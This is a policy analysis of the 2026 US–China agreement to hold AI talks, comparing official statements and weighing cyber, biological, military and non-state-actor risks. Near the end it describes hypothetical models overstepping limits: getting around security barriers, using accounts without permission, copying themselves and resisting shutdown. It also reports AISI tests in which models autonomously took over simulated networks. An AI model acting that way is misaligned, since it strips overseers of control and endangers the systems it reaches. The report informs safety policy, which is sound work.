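The release of Mythos better explains the timing, since the two governments were considering official talks within weeks of it. Singer argued just before the summit that both sides had begun to take extreme risks from AI seriously, which they had not both done in 2024. Axios wrote that the two countries shared an interest in keeping dangerous systems from getting loose. Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, told Semafor that he supported the talks because the Chinese would face threats from AI just as Americans would.

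Bessent's own account also depends on this explanation. He wanted a protocol against non-state actors, and China would have little reason to help write one unless it feared them too. A US lead in AI might explain why Washington was confident enough to offer talks, but not what the two governments would discuss.

Both governments feared AI, but not necessarily the same thing about it. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem. The same month, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them. A government that mainly fears its rival's models has a reason to talk but also a reason to hold back.

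The danger to China came partly from the American lead itself. The American company that owned Mythos had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to it, Semafor noted, citing a New York Times report. American banks could use warnings from Washington to repair their software, but Chinese institutions had no such help, even though Mythos could find weaknesses in software they used too. Beijing may therefore have been interested in talks partly because it was behind, as Lawder's version of the argument has it, but more out of worry about Mythos than respect for American strength.

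Bessent was also answering senators who feared that talks would help China steal American technology when he insisted that America was ahead and would stay ahead. That would explain why he spoke of spreading "U.S. values" while discussing talks between two superpowers. If the protocol was to be joint, China would have a say in its contents, and Bessent did not explain how it could then spread American practices to the rest of the world.

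### Trump's answers on the flight home

Trump spoke about AI for about a minute on 15 May, during a long exchange with reporters about Iran, Taiwan and other subjects. According to the Senate Democrats' transcript, a reporter asked what he wanted to get done on AI and whether he had raised it. Trump said he had. He said America was "leading by a lot", with China second and very strong, and that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together. He then began a sentence about Xi, "And he's very", but the reporter interrupted to ask what kind of guardrails he meant, and Trump did not return to the point.

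Trump's answer was "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two governments had no such standard, and the technology news site The Next Web observed the same day that they had not agreed on the record what guardrails would cover. Trump then said AI could do a great deal in health, medicine, "operations" and the military, all of which he presented as opportunities. He said AI also had "some drawbacks" but did not name any. Within two sentences, he went from "we probably will" to "We're going to work together."

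The reporter named the dangers, suggesting "biological, nuclear, cyber", and Trump replied, "Could be, yeah. Could be." The Hill reported that he nodded as he said it, so he seems to have accepted the list, at least loosely. When the reporter asked whether he and Xi had specifically discussed those risks, Trump said they had discussed almost everything except a reduction of tariffs, which is too general to confirm that they had.

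On the same day, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) attributed this list to Trump. Written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, it reported that according to Trump, he and Xi had talked about guardrails in "biological, nuclear, cyber, and other areas". Readers who had not seen the transcript would have thought the two presidents had discussed these topics, but the evidence shows only that a journalist proposed them and that Trump did not object.

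Trump was vaguer than Bessent on nearly every point. Bessent described whom the protocol should stop, what form the understanding would take and a plan to start talks. Trump mentioned "guardrails" and an intention to cooperate, which he qualified with "possibly" and "probably". Both said the United States was ahead, but Trump did not give this as the reason for the talks. Trump did add one detail, that he and Xi had talked about AI in person, while Bessent had described what the two countries would do.

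His description of that conversation calls for some caution. In the answer just before it, he said that Nvidia's H200 chips "didn't come up" with Xi, then said a few sentences later that they did. He also spoke loosely about agreement. When a reporter pressed him on what Xi had committed to on nuclear weapons, he said he did not want to say that anybody had committed, "but we have a very good understanding". His statement that the two countries were going to work together on AI may have meant only an understanding of this kind. Four months later he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

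### The White House fact sheet

The fact sheet the White House published on 17 May does not mention AI. It is mostly about trade, with a shorter opening part on the US–China relationship as a whole, Xi's planned visit to Washington, Iran, and the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea.

Its purpose partly explains this. The title promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and talks about AI had no sales figure to report. But the opening part also includes security matters without detailed terms. The line on North Korea, for example, records only a "shared goal". A sentence announcing talks on AI would have fitted there easily, so somebody either decided against it or did not think of AI as a result of the summit.

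The fact sheet's omission of the AI talks proves little. Trump said on the plane that he had discussed Taiwan, fentanyl and China's nuclear weapons with Xi, but the fact sheet mentions none of these. It also leaves out the tariff cuts, which China's commerce ministry had announced the day before, as Fortune (2026) reported. The fact sheet was evidently not a complete record of what the presidents had discussed, or even of what one side thought they had agreed. China later confirmed the AI dialogue, as Domino Theory reported, so Bessent had not simply invented it.

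The omission suggests that the AI talks ranked below the summit's other results. When Kernen asked for concrete progress, Bessent had listed purchases and the two boards, which became the core of the fact sheet. His list also left out AI. Officials had every reason to advertise the summit's achievements, so the most likely explanation is that the two sides had settled nothing about AI beyond wanting to talk.

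Domestic politics may also help explain the omission. The administration had spent more than a year denouncing AI regulation, Axios noted, and was in the middle of a month-long argument over how to oversee the release of powerful models. A written promise to discuss guardrails with China could have been awkward then. However, no official has explained the omission, and it may have been accidental.

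## What did China say had been agreed?

China confirmed in one sentence that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said this on 19 May, four days after Trump left Beijing. By then the ministry had put out at least seven other accounts or answers about the visit, only one of which mentioned AI.

### The record from 14 to 18 May

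China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its readout of the formal talks at 3 p.m. on 14 May. According to the readout, Xi wanted more exchanges and cooperation in the economy and trade, health, agriculture, tourism, contacts between the two peoples, and law enforcement. He also wanted better use of diplomatic and military channels. No journalist asked about AI at that day's briefing, which the ministry published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026* (2026).

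China released two more summaries on 15 May. *Xi, Trump reach series of new common understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, carried a spokesperson's statement. *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was the readout of the meeting at Zhongnanhai. Both refer to practical cooperation in general but don't mention AI.

That afternoon the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi asked Guo whether the talks had produced any outcomes on AI and how the two countries planned to carry them out. He replied, without mentioning the United States, that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026).

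This was not a sign that Beijing disputed Bessent's announcement the previous day. In the same briefing, Guo also avoided direct answers about Boeing aircraft, American oil, beef and rare earths, yet China's account of the summit later included the purchase of 200 aircraft. When the New York Times asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on semiconductors, Guo said only that China had often made clear its position on American chip exports.

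On 18 May, CCTV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun to comment on the White House's fact sheet. Guo said the presidents had charted the course for dialogue and cooperation in diplomacy, trade, military contacts, law enforcement "and other fields" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026). AI may have been one of those other fields.

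The ministry has not explained why it waited until the next day to confirm the dialogue. Timing might explain the first omission. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs reproduced, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about the AI race "last night". If he meant the banquet on the evening of 14 May, they spoke after the ministry had posted its readout. But timing cannot explain the omissions on 15 and 18 May, and Bessent had announced the talks before the banquet began. Perhaps Chinese officials were still deciding what to confirm.

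### The statement of 19 May

A reporter from CCTV, the state broadcaster, told Guo that the two sides had reportedly discussed "AI regulation" and agreed to have "dialogue and cooperation". The question was probably meant to let Guo give a prepared statement. He answered in two sentences. He did not repeat the word "regulation", and dialogue was the only thing he said the presidents had agreed to. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the two countries "need" to pursue cooperation.

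Guo called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", a phrase that presents the talks as a meeting of equals. Bessent had used a similar phrase, "two AI superpowers", but had also said that China was substantially behind. Trump went further on Fox News, saying Xi had been "very surprised" at how well the Americans had done. The ministry did not repeat Trump's claim or rank the two countries in any of its statements from the week of the summit.

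Guo also paired two tasks, promoting the development of AI and improving its governance, so the talks as he described them could cover more than limits. China had paired these subjects before. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), an account of the Geneva talks by the state broadcaster's international channel, reports that the delegations discussed both the risks of AI and ways to promote its development. The statement of 19 May, however, does not contain the word "risk".

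Guo said the aim was for AI to contribute to social progress and "the common welfare of the international community". The talks were therefore also meant to benefit countries that were not taking part.

Guo did not mention non-state actors or a protocol. His answer was only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that China objected to either, especially since some Chinese scholars were publicly worried about non-state actors. But it means that, in May, only American statements supported Bessent's account of the talks' purpose. Beijing had not committed to an agenda and could still bring up chips or anything else it counted as development.

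The ministry later gave the agreement more prominence. On 24 July spokesman Lin Jian said China wanted to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Xinhua's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly guard against the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. This was closer to Bessent's concern, though Xi did not refer specifically to non-state actors either.

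### "Launch", "hold" or "resume"

English versions of Guo's statement differ. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which appeared about two hours before the ministry's translation, says the presidents agreed to "hold" dialogue. The ministry and CGTN (2026) use "launch", which suggests something new, while "hold" could equally describe another round of the talks that began in Geneva. CGTN also has "major AI powers" where the other two have "leading".

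The Chinese wording does not settle whether the talks would be new or a continuation. The newspaper National Business Daily used the verb *kaizhan* in its headline on the statement, which it lists below *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026). *Kaizhan* means to carry out an activity, and it can apply to one that is just starting or already under way. Xi used the same verb in September, when he said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue, according to the Chinese readout in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He had to add the word *jixu* to express "continue".

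The official English wording is also an unreliable guide to whether the talks are new. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the start of talks after the Woodside summit. Almost three years later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said in a single sentence that the two countries had agreed to "establish" an AI dialogue and that its "next round" would be in November.

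Chinese scholars have described the dialogue both as new and as a resumption. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the presidents had agreed to "initiate" a dialogue. The Chinese translation that CISS published, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), uses "start" in one paragraph and "restart" in the next. The CISS podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) uses "resume".

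"Resumed" is the better description. In 2024 China called the Geneva talks the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which implied that more would follow, and it used the same name in 2026. But Guo did not mention Geneva or call the coming meeting the second, so his statement did not tie the new talks to the delegations or topics of 2024.

### The American and Chinese statements compared

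The table compares Guo's statement of 19 May with what Bessent and Trump said in interviews and to reporters during and just after the summit. The estimate of when talks might begin is Bessent's, as reported by aisafetychina, and China did not confirm it.

| | Bessent and Trump | Guo Jiakun, 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the talks | Discussions of "guardrails"; Bessent also promised a "protocol" | "Government-to-government dialogue" |
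| Purpose | Bessent: best practices that keep powerful models from non-state actors | Promote the development of AI and improve its governance |
| Who benefits | Not stated; Bessent wanted to spread American practices and values to the world | Society and the whole international community |
| Standing of the two countries | The US well ahead, China second | "Two leading AI powers" |
| Start | Bessent: perhaps within four to eight weeks | No date |
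| Left out | The UN and other countries' part in making rules | Non-state actors, a protocol, an American lead and any specific danger |

The two accounts are compatible, since a dialogue could produce a protocol, and keeping models away from criminals could count as governance. But Bessent promised more than Guo. He described a result and, according to aisafetychina, counted the talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, while Guo confirmed only that the two governments would meet.

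When Fox News asked Trump whether there would be guardrails, he said there could be, but that agreeing on them was "a little hard" for two countries in competition with each other. This was closer to Guo's caution than to Bessent's optimism, which went further than either president's public position supported.

### The dialogue and the United Nations

China has long argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu set out this principle in New York in September 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that all countries should have "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", that nobody should use AI to maintain hegemony, and that common rules should develop gradually, based on broad consensus. In April 2026, about five weeks before the summit, China's envoy in Vienna, Li Song, repeated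 that his government firmly supported the UN's role, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

On 28 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, where the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, a journalist from a foreign outlet asked Guo whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the journalist said that China had favoured a broad multilateral approach, with ethical rules and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the United States had preferred one limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties. The journalist said the new arrangement looked more like the American idea, and also asked whether a bilateral mechanism could serve as the framework for governing AI worldwide.

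Guo did not answer yes or no to either question. He said China had consistently held that the UN should be the main channel and that the global system should be fair and equitable. He added that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue and other channels.

The Chinese text of Guo's remarks in National Business Daily puts the UN first and presents the dialogue with Washington as an addition. Xinhua's English report, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), opens with the dialogue and mentions the UN only in the third paragraph. Readers of the English report could easily think that China now gave priority to talks with Washington. But by "consistently", Guo meant that China's position had not changed.

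He gave two reasons for talking to the Americans. The dialogue was a path towards AI "for good and for all", and it was part of a relationship of constructive strategic stability "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The second reason concerns relations between the two countries and has little to do with rules for the rest of the world. In May, the White House had added "fairness and reciprocity" to the Chinese phrase. By September, Beijing was using both words itself, with "respect" in front of them.

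China can consistently support both the UN's role and the dialogue as long as the dialogue makes no rules for anyone else. Exchanging views or warning each other of accidents does not take a decision away from the UN. A protocol of best practices that Washington and Beijing wrote together and expected others to follow would be harder to reconcile with Ma's principle of equal decision-making. Guo's use of the word "dialogue" in May avoided that difficulty.

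### How Chinese scholars saw the talks

Scholars in China published a lot about AI around the time of the visit. Aisafetychina, which collected their views, cautioned that these help shape the debate there but are not government policy. Most of the articles appeared before 19 May, so they are better evidence of what the scholars wanted from talks than of what the presidents had agreed.

Xiao Qian wrote on 12 May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic, and recommended narrow topics on which the two countries' interests overlap. She suggested exchanges on how to test models for safety, exercises in which officials respond to an imagined AI emergency, and ways to communicate about real incidents. Like Bessent, she worried that AI could give non-state actors new means of attack, specifically for cyber or biological attacks. She also feared that one country might mistake a malfunction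 in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set three conditions for the talks. The first was reciprocity. She argued that China would not accept being "folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's promise to spread American practices. She also wanted to confine the talks to high-risk matters, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security did not become a pretext for restricting civilian AI or scientific exchange. Her last condition was openness to developing countries, because she thought global governance should not be limited to a few technological powers.

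The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, argued in an essay of 13 May that only China and the United States had the capacity and resources to lead the world towards effective AI governance. It cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. Cai would presumably have agreed that the two countries mattered most, but she put more weight on who else took part.

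Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, had the widest agenda. He wanted to extend the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and to bring it into the UN. He also proposed cooperation on terrorist misuse of AI, its effects on employment, and its use for public health and against climate change. Much of this would fit Guo's terms "development" and "governance" but not the purpose Bessent described.

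Xiao Junyong, in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), warned that the two countries' chance to cooperate was narrowing as AI moved into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making. Before the visit, scholars at Fudan University wrote that much would depend on whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and long-term dialogue. A later Fudan article, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credited the summit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework.

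People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, is closer to the leadership than any of these scholars. In a June commentary, it called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). It also accused "some people" in the United States of using investment restrictions, chip controls and limits on cloud computing as weapons. On 25 June, People's Daily Online (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite the presidents' agreement. Guo's statement had mentioned none of these grievances, but five weeks later the party's press was using the agreement to argue against American restrictions.

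## Which AI dangers were the talks meant to address?

In May 2026 the only danger that an official named as a subject for the talks was that non-state actors might obtain powerful AI models. Press reports added autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly, and experts raised biological weapons and nuclear command. Much of the concern was about cyberattacks, because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people.

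### Who named which danger

Bessent named non-state actors as a danger the talks were meant to address. The only evidence that the talks were also meant to cover biological, nuclear and cyber dangers is Trump's remark "Could be." Guo Jiakun named no danger when he confirmed the dialogue, and Xi did not speak of misuse and human control until September.

Press accounts of the agenda go further. The Wall Street Journal's list from before the summit, which The Daily Signal repeated, included unexpected model behaviour and autonomous weapons as well as non-state actors. In July, Reuters reported a different list for the talks planned ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) summarised it as covering models that could reshape military power, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upend labour markets. Neither list is an official agenda, and neither includes biological weapons.

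Accounts of these dangers come mainly from experts. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum on the summit that Mythos had increased concern in both capitals about cyber, biosecurity and loss-of-control risks. The Center for a New American Security in Washington suggested on 4 May that Trump begin with the topic of nuclear weapons (CNAS 2026).

| Danger | Officials | Press reports on the agenda | Experts |
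|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent, 14 May | Wall Street Journal, May | Xiao Qian |
| Cyberattacks | Trump's "Could be", 15 May | Reuters, July | DigiChina |
| Biological weapons | Trump's "Could be", 15 May | None | DigiChina |
| Military AI and nuclear command | Trump's "Could be" to "nuclear", 15 May | Wall Street Journal, May; Reuters, July | CNAS |
| Models outside human control | Xi, September | Wall Street Journal, May | Kelly and colleagues |
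| Loss of jobs | None | Reuters, July | Sun Chenghao |

The rows overlap, since a non-state actor is a kind of user and might attempt a cyberattack. Bessent had also spoken at length about cyberattacks on banks, but he described them as a problem for American regulators and companies to solve at home.

### What Mythos Preview could do

To carry out a cyberattack, an attacker usually has to find a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, and then write an exploit, code that uses the weakness to crash the program or take control of it. An AI model that can do both lets unskilled people attempt attacks that were beyond them, and lets skilled attackers work on many targets at once. Banks, hospitals and power companies in the US and China run much of the same software, so an exploit that works in one country may work just as well in the other.

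Anthropic (2026) said that Mythos Preview, the version announced on 7 April, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Examples in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* included a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system built with security in mind, and one in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed.

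Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion about each of the two skills. Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits. On an index that combines about fifteen tests, it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

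It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and Epoch AI thought older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a code library that many tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security startup, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it.

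If AISLE is even partly right, restricting access to one model protects less than it seems to. The strongest argument for restricting Mythos Preview is based on its exploits.

### Why the restricted release worried both capitals

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix important software first. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

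Officials in Washington worried both that attackers would get such a model and that defenders would go without it. Federal Reserve vice chair Bowman said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Anthropic opened the model to more than 150 organisations in June. The government then ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

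China was shut out from the start, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there, even in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials initially saw the claims about Mythos as American hype or a pretext for keeping China out. They later feared that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave its telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. She thought this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. One Chinese commentary, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, was more sympathetic to Anthropic. It called the release a high-stakes bet that publicity would spur people to improve their defences, whereas wider access might set off a catastrophe.

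In August, officials in Beijing still feared that models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, and they asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to a report summarised in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Washington could point to its own concern, noted in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, that Chinese companies were training their systems on American models. A customer with access to Mythos could use its answers for this kind of training, known as distillation.

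In the weeks before 7 July, Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters story cited in Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). Trivium's analysts thought Beijing wanted the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington was developing.

### The British network tests

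Josh Kamdjou, head of the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that understanding a vulnerability is a long way from carrying out an operation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a full operation. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model try to take them over without human help.

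| Month (2026) | Network | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
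| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and that it completed 22 on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once someone had given it access.

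AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over a second network, built around industrial equipment, that no model had beaten before. Any protocol the two governments might write would miss such improvements if it required testing only before a model's first release.

AISI also measures progress by the length of tasks. It estimates how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

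Zero Energy, the network in the December test, was much harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for office work, management and research, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the results evidence of a rapid advance since April. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its typical run took longer than that title suggests, with a median of 15.4 hours, and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 42.6 hours and $429.

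The test still differed from a real attack in several ways. Automatic protection was running, but no security team was watching, and AISI had switched off one Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. Most real organisations keep much of their work in the cloud, but Zero Energy kept none of its work there.

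AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. It better reflects what someone who stole the weights could do, because a thief could try to remove the safeguards. Theft is one of the routes that Bessent's protocol would have had to close.

All the models in these tests were American. Singer expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos soon and to pose comparable risks. The American government estimated that China's public models were eight months behind American ones, which would put that around December 2026. It could take longer if China is further behind in computer security than in other fields, as the same tests suggested.

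### What the two countries could share about cyberattacks

Rivals can safely share much about how they test models. Singer proposed that the United States and China compare ways of organising red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. The two countries could also warn each other about vulnerabilities once a fix is available, and about the methods of criminal gangs that attack them both. Under his proposal, they would not share the prompts that testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data.

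Triolo went further in the DigiChina forum. He wanted Washington at least to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of models like Mythos. The idea is attractive because China's infrastructure is connected to everyone else's. But a model searching for security flaws in Chinese systems would also find flaws that exist in American systems running the same software, and Chinese intelligence services could exploit them before anyone fixed them. The proposal becomes more practical if Americans run the model and share only the fixes, but Beijing would then have to show them its code or trust their results.

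Hacking by the two governments is harder to discuss, because neither president is likely to want a protocol that would require him to describe such operations. On the flight home from Beijing, a reporter asked Trump whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said he had, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too", he said, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript. When the reporter mentioned Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure, Trump said that was very possible and that the United States was doing things to China as well.

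### Biological and other mass-casualty weapons

An AI model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining published research, suggesting a plan or working out why an experiment had failed. The person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A contagious disease can spread across borders, so each country has a direct interest in preventing an attack that begins in the other.

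The AISI network tests do not measure any of this, and Trump offered no evidence about it when he answered the reporter. He also did not make clear what he meant by "nuclear". He could have meant a terrorist group that wants help building a bomb, but the main obstacle there is getting uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. He could also have meant AI in the two countries' own nuclear forces, which would be a very different subject for talks.

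In a poll that Salvador cited, 77% of American respondents supported a deal with China to make sure terrorists could not use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9% opposed it. This suggests that such a deal would be easy to defend in the United States, but the poll did not measure how much AI models can help with such attacks.

Testing is again the most promising thing to share, though less can be shared safely than for cyberattacks. A detailed list of the questions a model must not answer would help the people it is meant to stop. Singer would withhold any specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into their models. Better physical security at biological laboratories carries less risk, and he thought countries worldwide would have to introduce it.

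He also had some evidence that Chinese and American testers could understand one another. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Two laboratories that independently reach similar results have a basis for comparing methods without giving each other access to their models.

### Military AI and nuclear command

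An autonomous weapon could mistake a civilian vehicle for a target or fire on a foreign patrol that meant no harm. A model in an early-warning system could misread sensor data and report a missile attack that is not happening. Such mistakes are most dangerous between two armed rivals, because the side that is under attack, or believes it is, may have little time to find out what went wrong. Scholars at Fudan University, like Xiao Qian, feared that a government might take a malfunction for an attack, a risk they attributed to the complexity and opacity of AI systems.

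Armed forces rarely publish how well their AI systems perform, so the evidence from 2026 is mostly about diplomacy. CNAS noted that the Biden administration needed a year of "grinding diplomacy" to obtain the single sentence of 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In May, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization", but Arms Control Today reported that Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. An understanding on military decisions followed in November 2026.

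Neither government would hand over its weapons software or the data its warning systems use, but both could state which decisions they reserve for people and quickly tell each other when a machine has malfunctioned. Fudan University's scholars, citing the Brookings Institution, described working channels for reporting incidents, categorizing risks and communicating in a crisis, even if neither side accepts hard limits on what it may build. A message that a drone has gone astray reveals little, but its value depends on whether the other side believes it.

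### Models acting outside human control

Developers increasingly let models carry out long tasks on their own. A model might then pursue its goal in ways nobody intended, such as getting around a security barrier or using accounts without permission. In more extreme scenarios, it would copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. It could end up on servers in another country, whose government might mistake it for an attack.

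On loss of control, the press went further than the officials. While Kelly and colleagues were in China in April to discuss the subject, a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Bessent did not mention runaway systems when he described the talks three weeks later. By October the American government was treating loss of control as a practical problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency urged developers to stop models from escaping closed test environments.

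In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network using a mistake in the router that the testers had overlooked. AISI had told it to break in, so the result is not evidence that the model disobeys people. But a model trying to leave a test environment could look for similar mistakes.

Neither country gains if a laboratory in the other loses control of a model, so loss of control is a natural subject for cooperation. The two sides could compare, at least in outline, how they test whether models might escape control and how they build barriers to contain them. But an exact description of the barriers would help an intruder, and a full incident report might reveal what a company's unreleased models can do.

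### Misuse by non-state actors

Unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had already done preparatory work on Bessent's subject, the risks from non-state actors. In 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of those risks, according to Tech Policy Press. Criminals in one country can use a model from a second to attack victims in a third, so no government can deal with them entirely by itself.

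According to the December figures, an attempt on a company network costs $168, which a criminal gang could easily pay. This suggests why the problem had become more urgent. Getting a model without safeguards is harder, which is why the two countries' policies on publishing model weights matter so much.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, wanted the two governments to open official channels, write non-binding safety guidelines and share limited information about misuse. A useful warning might describe how a group got access to a model and what it tried to do, without revealing how an intelligence agency learned of it. The governments would still have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor. Some hackers work for criminal gangs and for a state at different times, and a government has little reason to report people it employs.

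### Why third parties are easier to discuss

When the danger comes from a criminal or terrorist group, both governments are potential victims. Neither has to admit wrongdoing or give up a weapon, and each gains if the other improves its defences against the group. Military AI is harder to discuss because each side would have to describe forces it prefers to keep secret, and could put little trust in the other's promise to limit them without some way of checking it.

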